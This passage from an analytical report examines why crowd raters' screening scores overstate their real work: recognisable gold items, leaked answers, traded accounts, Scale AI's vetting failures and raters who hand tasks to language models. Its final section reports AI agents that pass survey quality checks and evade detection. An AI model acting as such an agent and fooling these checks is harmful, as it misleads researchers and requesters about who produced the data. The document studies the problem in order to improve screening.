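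When the marking was reliable, workers seemed to spend the first three pages finding out whether they could trust the boxes. After that, they spent noticeably longer on marked items than the control group spent on its unmarked gold items, and less time on the other items. The total time per page did not change significantly. These times match what the model predicts, but average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% in the control group, and accuracy on the ordinary items did not fall.

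The paper's charts appear to have the labels for gold and ordinary items the wrong way round. As printed, they show control workers scoring 81.90% on gold items and 65.85% on ordinary ones. With one gold item in every five, the average would be 69.1%, about ten points below the reported 79.4%. Swapping the labels gives 78.7%. For reliable marking, the swap gives exactly the reported 87.3%, while the printed labels give 88.6%. The swap also fits the study's design, because Checco and colleagues deliberately used harder items as gold so that workers would sometimes miss one and discover that the boxes were right. In a pilot, workers averaged 80.4% on the gold items and 89.7% on the others.

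With the labels corrected, the results are:

| | Gold items | Ordinary items | Gold minus ordinary, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 65.9% | 81.9% | −16 |
| Reliable marking | 89.0% | 86.9% | +2 |

Accuracy on ordinary items rose by about five points, which Checco and colleagues report as a slight and statistically insignificant increase. Accuracy on gold items rose by 23 points. A requester who saw only the gold scores would conclude that the work had improved more than four times as much as it had. In the control group, gold scores understated the quality of ordinary work because the gold items were harder. When the gold items were marked, their scores slightly overstated it instead. The screening score can therefore become inflated relative to ordinary work even when the ordinary work gets no worse.

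The correction also weakens the paper's most striking claim. Checco and colleagues report that, after the first three pages, accuracy on ordinary items was 63.64% in the control group and 92.31% with reliable marking. If the labels are wrong, those figures are for gold items, and accuracy on ordinary items was 76.1% and 85.6%, an improvement of 9.5 percentage points instead of 28.7.

Checco and colleagues suggest that accuracy on ordinary items held up, even though workers spent less time on them, because workers felt less stress or mental strain once they no longer had to guess where the checks were. Another possibility is that studying the marked items closely helped workers understand the awkward definitions, which then helped them with the other items. Or the time they saved may have been adding little to accuracy, because the ordinary items were easier than the gold items on the same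 page and extra care probably had less effect on them.

This last explanation affects how far the result applies elsewhere. Requesters usually choose gold items that are clearer than the ordinary work, not harder. Workers who recognised that kind of gold would shift attention from difficult items to easy ones, and the loss on ordinary items could be larger than Checco and colleagues observed.

Unreliable marking had much less effect. Workers spent somewhat less time on the other items when a page had a marked one, but overall accuracy and time per page did not differ significantly from the control group's. Checco and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust. This fits the model if q stands for what workers believe. Any item on a page of five had a 20% chance of being gold, so an orange box with a stated confidence of 10%, taken literally, meant that the item was less likely to be gold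 than one picked at random. The paper does not mention any false alarms, though. A worker who realized that boxes appeared only on gold items could have relied on all of them, but the results suggest that few did.

The experiment is small. Each condition had 100 items with five judgements per item, for a total of 1,500 judgements across all conditions. That is about six per worker, or little more than one page. Some workers did several pages, but the later results depend on very few answers. After the third page, the control figures of 63.64% and 76.14% match 14 correct answers out of 22 on gold items and 67 out of 88 on ordinary ones. The figures for reliable marking match 24 out of 26 and 89 out of 104. Answers from the same worker also tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers would. Checco and colleagues recommend a study that follows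 the same workers for longer.

The workers in the two marking conditions also knew that the requester had supplied the boxes. After reading about such an unusual tool in the instructions, they might have suspected that the requester was interested in all of their answers, and would then have had a q above zero even on unmarked items. A worker who had secretly obtained the same information in an ordinary job would have less reason to suspect this. Because the three conditions were separate experiments with different people, differences between the groups could explain some of the difference in results. None of the experiments tested whether workers would choose to use such a tool.

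Because of these limits, the result does not prove that recognisable gold is harmless. It is evidence against the cruder version of the model, in which workers stop trying wherever they believe nobody is checking. The people in this experiment shifted their time in the expected direction, but only partly, and they still did the rest of the job well.

### Visible gold with feedback

Some requesters reveal gold items on purpose. Visible gold gives workers regular feedback on their accuracy, so it trains them as well as testing them. The most detailed test of this is a study by Hettiachchi and colleagues in which workers drew boxes around faces. In the study's first round, visible gold was the only remedy that worked. Bonuses after the task did not help, and neither did having workers improve on earlier workers' boxes.

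Hettiachchi and colleagues then tried several versions of visible gold. Testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals maintained quality significantly better than either alone. Adding consequences, such as warnings and bonuses, improved it further. The best version adjusted the testing as workers went along and put them in tiers with different consequences. It raised accuracy by 7.5% over a baseline without visible gold, and by 5.7% over a basic version of it.

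Those two percentages imply that the basic version was only about 1.7% better than the baseline (1.075 / 1.057 = 1.017). Most of the improvement therefore came from the changes Hettiachchi and colleagues made in the second round, including the consequences. The result is much stronger evidence for a well-designed system of feedback, testing and rewards than for the idea that simply revealing the gold items makes people work better.

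Hettiachchi and colleagues review earlier studies that support the same conclusion. Le and colleagues used visible gold in a task where workers judged relevance. After a training phase, workers saw one gold item for every four others. Workers whose accuracy fell too low were warned and advised to reread the instructions, and those who did not improve could not continue. Gadiraju and colleagues compared training before the task with corrections during it. Across four types of task, including spam detection and transcribing text from images, training improved performance by 5% and reduced the time taken by 40%.

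Neither study provides much evidence about how carefully raters work on unchecked items. Gadiraju and colleagues treated every question as gold (q = 1 in the model), so their workers had no unchecked items. The workers' improvement shows that feedback can teach people to do a task better and faster, but not whether they would have worked as well on questions they knew nobody would mark.

Feedback can improve a rater's skill and so raise R, their accuracy on ordinary items at full effort. For example, it can show how tightly a box should fit around a face, or where a problem with size ends and a problem with fit begins. Care affects how close the rater comes to R. Suppose a rater's careful accuracy is 80% and feedback raises it to 88%. If the rater then takes less care over ordinary items because they can recognise the gold, and loses five points, the delivered accuracy W is 83%. The work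 has improved by three points even though R − W has grown from zero to five.

This may be what happened in both sets of experiments, though neither measured skill and care separately. If so, visible gold will probably help most while raters are still learning the task. A rater who already understands the criteria has little to learn from another correction and still has an incentive to neglect unchecked items. Raters may also learn too much from a few examples. Le and colleagues found that the mix of answers among the training items affected the results, and that an even mix worked best. Hettiachchi and colleagues note more generally that the choice of examples can introduce bias. In preference work, a rater might learn that the research team likes short answers and favor them even where the team would not.

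The consequences in Hettiachchi and colleagues' best design act on L, the loss from failing a gold item. Warnings and bonuses raise L, so care pays at a lower q. Tiers can also raise L for raters with good records, who can drop a tier long before they approach the limit for removal. Suppose a rater believes only one item in 20 is gold. With the earlier figures, care is then worth three cents and costs four. If the risk of dropping a tier raises the loss from a failed gold item from $2 to $3, care is worth four and a half cents and pays again. Raising L doesn't help on items where the rater is certain that q is zero.

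For that reason, the timing of the disclosure matters a lot. A label shown before the rater answers lets them separate the items that count from the ones that don't. If feedback arrives only after the answer, the rater learns that the last item was gold but still has to guess about the next one, and each correction is a reminder that the checks are real. If gold items appear at unpredictable points, q can stay at its average, or even rise in the rater's mind, while the rater still benefits from the training.

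Feedback after the answer still reveals that the item was a check and, in most designs, what the correct answer was. If the item comes up again, the rater can answer it correctly without skill or care, and so can anyone the rater has told about it.

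## Shared answers and tests taken by someone else

A rater can pass a test with answers from other people, or work under the account of someone else who took it. In both cases the score reflects someone else's ability. This error belongs to the first term of the split, S − T, as long as T is the accuracy of the person who does the ordinary work.

### What workers tell one another

Most conversation among crowdworkers has no effect on anyone's test score. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Suri and colleagues) used fieldwork and interviews to show that workers helped one another with administrative work, shared tips about well-paid tasks and reputable employers, and provided the company that people would otherwise find in a workplace. A later paper, *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016), adds that some workers completed tasks together.

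Yin and colleagues tried to map the connections among all Mechanical Turk workers. In August and September 2015, they posted a task that took about ten minutes and paid one dollar. Each worker chose a nickname, swapped nicknames with other workers they knew, and recorded those connections. The task drew 10,354 people, which the researchers consider close to a census of the active workforce. Of these, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one connection. Among the connected workers, half had no more than two connections, one had 321, and 994 belonged to a single linked group.

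The figure of 13.4% probably understates how widely a leaked answer could spread. Workers counted as connected only if they had exchanged nicknames with each other, but people can read a public forum without knowing anyone on it. Of all workers, 59.1% regularly used at least one forum, as did 55.5% of those with no recorded connection. Almost a third of the connected workers used several forums, so an answer posted on one could easily reach another.

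Yin and colleagues also found that, among connected pairs in the United States, 83.2% discussed tasks and 12.5% discussed day-to-day life. Discussing tasks could mean sharing answers or just mentioning that a job pays well, so these figures do not show how common answer sharing was. The researchers raise it as a possibility but did not measure it. Connected workers had a slightly higher average approval rate (98.6%, compared with 97.4% for the rest), but they also tended to have been on the platform longer, and good advice about which requesters to avoid would also raise approval rates.

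In an earlier survey of 300 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, only 28% read forums or blogs about the platform, and they reported far more discussion of pay and requesters' reputations than of what the tasks contained. About 13% of all the workers remembered ever seeing a discussion of the contents of a social science study. But workers did warn one another about attention checks, which could cost them their pay, even on boards where moderators deleted other details of a study. Such a warning makes an attention check much less useful, because anyone who knows to look for it can pass it.

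These findings suggest that workers share information that affects their income and have little interest in the rest. In experiments with undergraduates, participants also passed on information about a study when a correct answer earned a reward. Qualification tests also reward correct answers, so the low rate of gossip about psychology surveys is probably a poor guide to how often people share test answers.

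Applicants for AI work ask one another for help, though they may not get much. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Reddit posts asking how to pass the automated video interview at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. The replies came from people with doctorates and experienced AI workers who had also failed to get a contract and could see no pattern in who succeeded. When an interview's criteria are undisclosed, the answers are hard to leak, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the interview measures skill at rating.

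Requesters can leak material themselves. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Google Docs files belonging to the data company Scale AI that anyone with the link could open. The files contained internal instructions and training data from its work for large AI developers. Studying leaked instructions might make an applicant better at the job, but memorising an answer key would improve only their test score.

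Most of the measurements above come from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which the company scheduled to close permanently on 30 September 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk Is Closing* reports that only a fraction of users saw the notice on the site, and that most of the workers its author encountered heard about the closure from one another. Raters on newer platforms may be more or less connected than Mechanical Turk's workers were in 2015.

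### Familiar questions

Raters can also learn a test by seeing it more than once. A small group of people often does much of the work on a platform, so the same people come back repeatedly. Across 132 academic studies on Mechanical Turk, the busiest 10% of workers supplied 41% of the 16,408 responses.

One experiment measured how this familiarity affects scores. The researchers gave 100 workers a well-known set of puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the worker must find the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. The researchers also gave the same workers puzzles with the same structure that they were unlikely to have seen.

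Workers' scores on the famous puzzles and on new ones of the same kind were closely correlated (0.79). But the number of tasks a worker had previously completed for the research group and its collaborators correlated 0.23 with the score on the famous puzzles and only 0.04 with the score on the new ones. Experienced workers seem to have done better on the famous puzzles because they already knew them.

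The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. But the researchers did not know who had seen the famous puzzles before, so they used general experience as a stand-in. The gain was probably larger among workers who had seen them.

### What a leak does to the ten-item test

In the earlier ten-item example, the weaker half of applicants are 70% accurate. Suppose 30% of that half know all ten answers and everyone else works without help.

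Of 1,000 applicants, 368 strong raters pass as before, along with the 150 weak raters who have the answers and 52 of the other 350 weak raters, who pass by luck. The 570 passers average 95.9% on the test, but their true accuracy is (368 × 90% + 202 × 70%) / 570, or 82.9%. The gap, which is still entirely S − T, has grown from 7.6 points to 13.0.

| Weak applicants who have the answers | Applicants who pass | Passers' test score | Passers' true accuracy | Gap in points |
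|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 94.3% | 86.6% | 7.6 |
| 10% | 48.5% | 94.9% | 85.2% | 9.7 |
| 30% | 57.0% | 95.9% | 82.9% | 13.0 |
| 50% | 65.5% | 96.6% | 81.2% | 15.4 |

With a 30% leak, the share of wrong answers in the ordinary work of people who pass the test rises from 13.4% to 17.1%. But more people pass and their average test score is higher, so a requester who watched only the test results would think recruitment was going well.

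The leak also means that raters who get ten out of ten are less accurate on average than those who get nine. Raters with a perfect score now have an average true accuracy of 80.4%, because almost half of them are weak raters who had the answers. Those who get nine out of ten average 86.4%. If the requester responds to poor work by demanding a perfect score, it will reject the more accurate group.

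A longer test helps much less against shared answers than against luck. With 40 items and a pass mark of 33, the gap is only 1.2 points when everyone works unaided, but 7.7 points if 30% of the weak applicants know all 40 answers. A longer answer key is harder to collect and remember, so fewer people might know all of it, but anyone who does will pass however long the test is.

A leak does more damage when the applicant pool is weak. When only one applicant in ten is strong and 30% of the weak ones have the answers, the people who pass average 97.4% on the test, but their true accuracy averages 73.4%. The gap is 24 points, compared with 15.8 for the same pool without a leak.

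The example assumes that strong applicants never use the answers, but they might, since even a good rater has a 26% chance of failing this test. If 30% of each group had the answers, the passers' score would be 97.1% and their true accuracy 83.4%. The gap would be slightly larger, at 13.7 points, but the work would be a little better because fewer strong raters would fail through bad luck.

Leaked answers to the qualification test don't help with gold items that ask different questions. A weak rater who got in with them will therefore average about 70% on fresh gold, and a 30-point fall is too large to be luck if it persists over many items. The fall is easy to miss if the requester adds the two scores together, because the leaked answers keep raising the rater's total long after admission. Under Figure Eight's default settings, someone with ten correct quiz answers needed only four of the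 next nine gold items to be above the 70% threshold at the end of nine pages, while someone with seven correct quiz answers needed seven.

### Supervised and unsupervised tests

No published figure gives the share of raters who pass with someone else's answers. The closest large body of evidence comes from psychologists who have compared ability test scores with and without a supervisor. In *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (2020), Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs combined 109 such comparisons from 49 studies with 100,434 participants. Scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31).

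If scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.20 means the average unsupervised person scores higher than 58% of supervised people. A pass mark that admits 20% of applicants under supervision would admit about 26% without it. Across the confidence interval, that figure would range from 23% to 30%.

An average difference this small can hide large gains by a few people. If one unsupervised person in ten cheated and those people accounted for the whole difference, each would have gained two standard deviations, enough to move someone of average ability into the top 3% of supervised scores. A screen that selects high scorers would then admit a disproportionate number of cheats.

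The difference was significantly smaller on tests whose answers are hard to look up online. Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs conclude that cheating biases unsupervised tests and that these tests are best suited to tasks of this kind. This should favour tests of preference work, because applicants can't search online for which of two newly written responses is better. But once an applicant posts the answer key on a forum, others can look up those answers too.

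Smaller studies also suggest that the type of question matters. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* compared 74 people who took an intelligence test under webcam supervision with two unsupervised groups of 75 and 77. Supervision had no significant effect overall, but the supervised group did significantly better at coming up with ideas, and slightly worse on memory, than the unsupervised people who had not agreed to a webcam. Memory is the easiest of the tested abilities to fake, since a person at home can write things down. Participants received the same payment whatever their score, though, so they had little to gain by cheating.

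University exams also provide some reassurance. At a large university in the American Midwest, nearly 2,000 students in 18 courses took both unsupervised online exams and supervised ones in person. Individual students' scores on the two were strongly correlated, and the researchers concluded that cheating either was not widespread or did little to raise scores. A student who has learned nothing in the course may struggle to look up good answers in the time allowed. But students in a course take an exam at roughly the same time, while applicants to a rating platform may take the same test months apart, which leaves much more time for the answers to spread.

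Asking raters whether they had help is unlikely to solve the problem. Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm gave 315 people an unsupervised knowledge test online, tested them again in a supervised laboratory, and used the two results to see what predicted cheating. The best predictors were people's answers and the records of their behavior during the test. Traditional self-report measures had no predictive value.

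### Accounts that change hands

Using new questions prevents raters from passing with memorised answers, but it doesn't help when a more capable person takes the test and someone else does the work. The score may be accurate for the test-taker, but the requester applies it to the wrong person. If someone who is 95% accurate qualifies an account and someone who is 70% accurate uses it, the score overstates the worker's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, even if the test is long and fair and all its questions are new.

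People buy and sell worker accounts. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Leib Litman and colleagues into who was behind bad survey data on Mechanical Turk. Litman found Facebook posts in which people traded worker identification numbers, as well as networks that exchanged advice on getting into surveys.

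His team recruited workers with a history of poor-quality answers and showed them pictures of objects whose names differ between American and Indian English. Of these workers, 96% gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The team also invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found real people, many with little English, rather than the automated programs others had suspected.

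These results show that account trading happens, but not how common it is. The researchers chose people with bad records, so 96% is not an estimate for the platform as a whole. A person in India also did not necessarily buy their account. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells access to vetted participants and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

More recent reporting has found the same trade in AI training accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found that social media posts that looked like recruitment came from people buying and selling access. It describes a black market in European accounts for companies that include Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real and fake AI training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content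 after the journalists raised the matter, but sellers continued to advertise "verified" accounts on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. The large AI training companies ban resale and say they have safeguards against it.

The number of groups is only weak evidence of how many accounts are in use. One group may sell hundreds and another none, and some sellers are scammers whose customers never get to rate anything. Account rental also happens outside annotation. Morris (2025), in *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts*, describes groups that sell or rent out drivers' accounts to people who could then avoid background checks. Driving and rating platforms are both vulnerable because they vet a person once and then trust the account.

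Misuse of an account does not always produce a false score. Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, writes that Nigerian freelancers worked on Outlier for months despite its geographic restrictions, until a surge of new users led the company to demand government identification and freeze thousands of accounts. This is an opinion piece that cites no sources, so its figures are uncertain. If those freelancers took the tests themselves, their scores were their own, and their location did not affect the screening gap. Someone who buys a European account because their own country is excluded might also be a better rater than the seller. Without test results from both buyers and sellers, we can infer little about the average size of the error from the existence of a market for accounts.

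An established account can conceal a change of user for some time, because its record averages old work with new. Suppose the seller had 990 of 1,000 tasks approved, and the buyer's work earns approval only 80% of the time. After n more tasks, the account's approval rate is

(990 + 0.8n) / (1,000 + n).

The account's lifetime approval rate stays at or above 95% until the buyer has completed about 267 tasks. If the seller had done 10,000 tasks with the same approval rate, the buyer could complete about 2,667. A requester that filters by lifetime approval would notice nothing until the rate fell below 95%. If it looked only at the last 50 tasks, it would see the drop much sooner, though chance would affect that rate more.

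Identity checks target the person more directly, but a check at registration only confirms who opened the account. To catch a later handover, the platform has to repeat the check or monitor people while they work, which reduces honest raters' privacy. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 the campaign group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries over Outlier's tracking and identity checks. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

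### Scale AI's "Bulba Experts"

The best-known account of failed vetting in AI work concerns a programme that Scale AI ran for Google. "Bulba" was a name for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the programme was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields. The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about it. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises them and gives the period as March 2023 to April 2024. (He calls this 11 months, though those dates are 13 months apart.)

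According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with what Scale called spam, which included gibberish, incorrect information and text from a language model. Former contractors told Inc. that many of these contributors still got paid and that some returned after Scale had removed them.

Admissions seem to have been the main weakness. A former contributor told Inc. that "they had no authentication at the beginning" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work for Scale's platform Remotasks, said clients required certain degrees but nobody checked that contributors had them. The manager also recalled that Scale's allocation team once put 800 spammers into the manager's group, where they filled all of its tasks with spam.

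A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The two accounts are partly compatible, because Scale could have admitted many unqualified people and still removed much of their work before delivery. Inc.'s documents are evidence of what contributors submitted, but they do not establish how much of it reached Google. The most damaging claims about admission come from former workers, who may have grievances, though their claims fit the documents' account of widespread spam.

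The reports give neither the contributors' test scores nor the accuracy of the work Google received, so the case cannot be used to measure the screening gap. It also differs from a leaked test or a rented account. If nobody checked a contributor's identity or degree, Google was relying on credentials that Scale had never confirmed, and even an excellent qualification test could not easily have shown who was doing the work.

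Scale's attempts to fix the problem were crude. Inc. reported that Scale told staff, in internal memos and guidelines, to refuse or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes competent raters along with careless ones. It also gives people in those countries a reason to rent an account from somewhere else, which makes it even harder for the company to know who earned a score.

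## Raters who hand the work to language models

Raters who have no leaked answers and nobody to take the test for them can still ask a chatbot. It can attempt questions that no one has posted on a forum, and raters can also use it for the paid work. Its effect on the gap between screening scores and real work depends on whether they use it for the test, the work, or both.

### On the test, at work, or both

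In this invented example, a rater working alone and with full care gets 78% of clear test questions and 72% of ordinary items right. A language model gets 96% of the test questions and 80% of the ordinary items right. The pass mark is 75%, the test is long enough that luck doesn't matter, and the gold items in the later work are like the test questions.

| Where the rater uses the model | Test score | Accuracy on ordinary items | Gap in points | Score on later gold items |
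|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78% | 72% | 6 | 78% |
| Test only | 96% | 72% | 24 | 78% |
| Work only | 78% | 80% | −2 | 96% |
| Both | 96% | 80% | 16 | 96% |

The gap is largest when the rater uses the model only on the test. The score then overstates the rater's ability by 18 points, all of them part of S − T. The other 6 points of the gap arise because ordinary items are harder than test items. A leaked answer key inflates the score in the same way.

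If the rater uses the model only at work, the gap between test score and work accuracy almost disappears. A requester who compared the test score with an audit would think the test predicted accuracy very well, even though it measured the rater's own judgment and the model now does the rating. Another rater might score 95% on the test, start using the same model, and also deliver 80%. The difference between the two raters' test scores would then not predict any difference in their work. If the stronger rater had been 88% accurate on ordinary items, using the model would have lowered their accuracy by eight percentage points.

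When the rater uses the model for both the screening test and the real work, the gap between the two scores is 96 − 80 = 16 points. The rater's own ability doesn't affect this gap, because the requester has tested and admitted a language model and is paying the rater only to operate it.

Comparing a rater's test score with their gold scores after admission can reveal some of this. The score falls from 96% to 78% if the rater stops using the model after the test, rises from 78% to 96% if the rater starts using it then, and doesn't change if the rater uses it throughout. A rise could also mean that the rater has learned the job, and a short test makes either change hard to detect. With 40 test questions and 40 later gold items, the rise is about 2.5 standard errors, but with a ten-question test it is only about 1.3.

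Screening can also increase the proportion of raters who use models. In the earlier ten-item example, half the applicants are 90% accurate, the other half are 70% accurate, and nine correct answers are enough to pass. Suppose a fifth of each half use a model that is 96% accurate on the test. Each model user has a 94.2% chance of passing, compared with 73.6% for strong applicants working alone and 14.9% for weak ones. Of 1,000 applicants, 543 pass, and 188 of those used the model, so the share of model users rises from 20% of applicants to 35% of those admitted.

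That calculation treats each user's answers as independent. If the users all paste the same ten questions into the same model, they will submit much the same answers, so nearly all will pass or nearly all will fail.

### Why models do well on gold items

Gold items tend to be clear cases, such as a pair in which one response gets a date wrong or breaks a written rule. A model can usually spot these faults, especially if the rater pastes in the guidelines. It probably does worse on close calls, where the answer depends on what the research team values.

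This overlap is hard to avoid when a reward model picks the gold items, as in Liu and colleagues' study, because an item that is clear to one model is likely to be clear to another.

In the earlier example, a half-committed rater picks the better response 82% of the time on the clear pair and 56% on the close one. If the rater instead uses a model that judges as well as a fully committed person, these figures rise to 95% and 62%. If the gold items are like the clear pair and the ordinary items are like the close one, the gap in accuracy between them grows from 26 points to 33, even though accuracy improves on both.

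Language models can pass attention checks even more easily. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review of the problem in psychology, concludes that autonomous AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

Chatbots also weaken one of the better defences of unsupervised tests, which is to use questions whose answers are hard to look up. Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs reported in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, that unsupervised testing inflated scores less when the answers were hard to find online. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot will answer an expert's new question even if nobody has published the answer.

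### Better answers and fewer judges

Requesters often collect several ratings of each item and take the majority, which works because different people make different mistakes. Raters who use the same language model may make the same mistakes, so even a requester who cares only about correct labels might object to a model that is better than the raters.

Suppose three people each choose between two responses, each is right 72% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

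0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.809.

If three raters who are each right 72% of the time all copy the same model's answers, each becomes right 80% of the time. The majority is also right 80% of the time, because the three answers are identical, so the final label is slightly less accurate than if the raters had worked independently. Two raters copying the model are enough to cause this, since they always outvote the third. The loss is larger with five raters, because the majority of five independent raters would be right 86.2% of the time. Real raters share some mistakes, so adding people helps less than this calculation suggests, but adding raters who copy the same answer doesn't help at all.

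The requester could have asked the model directly, probably for less money, but it paid people because it wanted something only they could supply. In preference work, that is usually evidence of what people like. If a developer wants to know whether people prefer its new chatbot to the old one, another chatbot's opinion does not answer the question, however often that chatbot matches the experts on gold items.

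Models can also have a consistent slant. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky and others, 2025 version) cites research in which models' answers to multiple-choice questions were closer to the opinions of liberal and wealthy people, and leaned in favour of the environment. OpenAI wanted a varied team of labellers for InstructGPT so that the team could recognise speech that different groups found offensive. If the members of such a team all consulted one model, their labels would lose some of that variety, even though the team itself was just as varied.

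Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants" (quoted in Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*). An identity check can confirm that a person owns the account, but not whether that person's answers come from a language model. Prolific and Mechanical Turk both prohibit using AI tools to complete tasks, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*.

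### Written summaries in 2023

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) reported the first well-known measurement, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words. They collected 46 usable summaries from 44 workers and estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries were produced with a language model.

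General-purpose detectors were not good enough at spotting summaries written by ChatGPT. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on 320 summaries ChatGPT wrote of the same abstracts. The classifier was 99% accurate on test summaries, and 97% accurate when those summaries were of abstracts it had not seen in training.

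The two ends of the estimate come from different thresholds. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries at least a 50% chance of being synthetic, and 15 of them at least a 98% chance. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 31% to 61% for the higher figure and from 20% to 45% for the lower.

The researchers checked the classifier against records of what workers typed and pasted. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. The classifier labelled the other five as human, which is reassuring but weak evidence, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 40% of human summaries would still have an 8% chance of getting all five right. The pasted summaries provide stronger evidence. Thirteen of them shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, so most of what those workers pasted had come from somewhere else, and the classifier labelled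 ten of the 13 as synthetic.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific that July. Three ways of counting put the share of model-written summaries among about 160 workers at 33% to 35%. The researchers then divided another 720 workers among nine conditions to see what would reduce it. Some workers received a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and others an indirect request to summarise the abstract in their own words. Some saw the abstract as an image, which they could not copy as text, and others could not copy or paste at all. The classifier's estimates were:

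| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut the estimate by a little over 40%. The indirect request had no significant effect on it.

The direct request changed what workers admitted much more than what they seem to have done. The share who said afterwards that they had used ChatGPT fell from 15.8% with no request or hurdle to 3.0% with the direct request alone, a drop of about four-fifths. The classifier's estimate fell by only about an eighth. The researchers also looked for near-certain signs of model use, such as an impossibly quick answer or leftovers from ChatGPT's web page. Of the 31 workers who showed such signs, only 11 admitted using it. A requester who forbids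 AI tools and then asks raters whether they complied should expect nearly all of them to say yes.

The model-written summaries preserved 40.1% of the abstracts' important keywords, compared with 31.2% for the human ones. In earlier research, this measure had correlated highly with people's judgements of quality. The model-written summaries were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% for similarity, compared with 27.1% for the human ones. A requester who graded the summaries by keywords would have given the highest marks to the workers who broke the rules. But the original version of the task was an experiment on how people lose information as they pass a message on, and even a better summary would have been useless for that if a model wrote it.

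Trying to prevent model use also had drawbacks. When the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model, the summaries kept fewer keywords. The researchers suspect that some honest workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. Disabling copy and paste also removes one of the best clues that someone has used a model.

Both studies chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for chatbots. The estimate of a third is therefore evidence about that kind of task in the summer of 2023. The share could have been much lower among raters choosing between two responses.

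### Automated respondents in 2026

More recent arguments are about AI agents, programs that can open a survey and complete it without further help. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site.

Critics accept that agents can do this but doubt that many people use them to do it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) say that Westwood does not distinguish between a person who gets help from a model, an agent that fills in a survey from a link a person gives it, and an agent that joins a platform and maintains a believable identity on its own. They argue that he showed only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. Maintaining an account is much harder, because platforms such as Prolific monitor each account's devices and behaviour over time.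 They also object that Westwood withheld his code. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

The distinction is less reassuring for requesters of paid ratings than for survey researchers, because a rater already has an account with a real identity and a history of approved work. If the rater gives an agent the link to the day's tasks, the agent doesn't need to maintain an identity of its own.

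*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a preprint funded by Prolific, estimates how often AI agents take part in online surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers of survey participants, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Mechanical Turk.

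Even the 16% may have little to do with language models. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots the researchers ran through the survey outperformed people on nearly all measures of quality. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, thinks the flagged responses probably came from older scripted bots. If he is right, a requester could have removed most of them with ordinary quality checks, but those checks would not have caught the chatbots.

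Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that nobody outside the company can verify the results, because it has not made its detector available to other researchers. Both objections seem fair. Prolific competes on the quality of its participants, so it gains from a finding that they are human. In an open letter on the debate, its chief executive, Bradley (2026), puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 from direct panels and $74.43 from marketplaces. But Westwood's critics object to his code on much the same grounds as he objects to their detector, and outsiders cannot fully check either side's main result.

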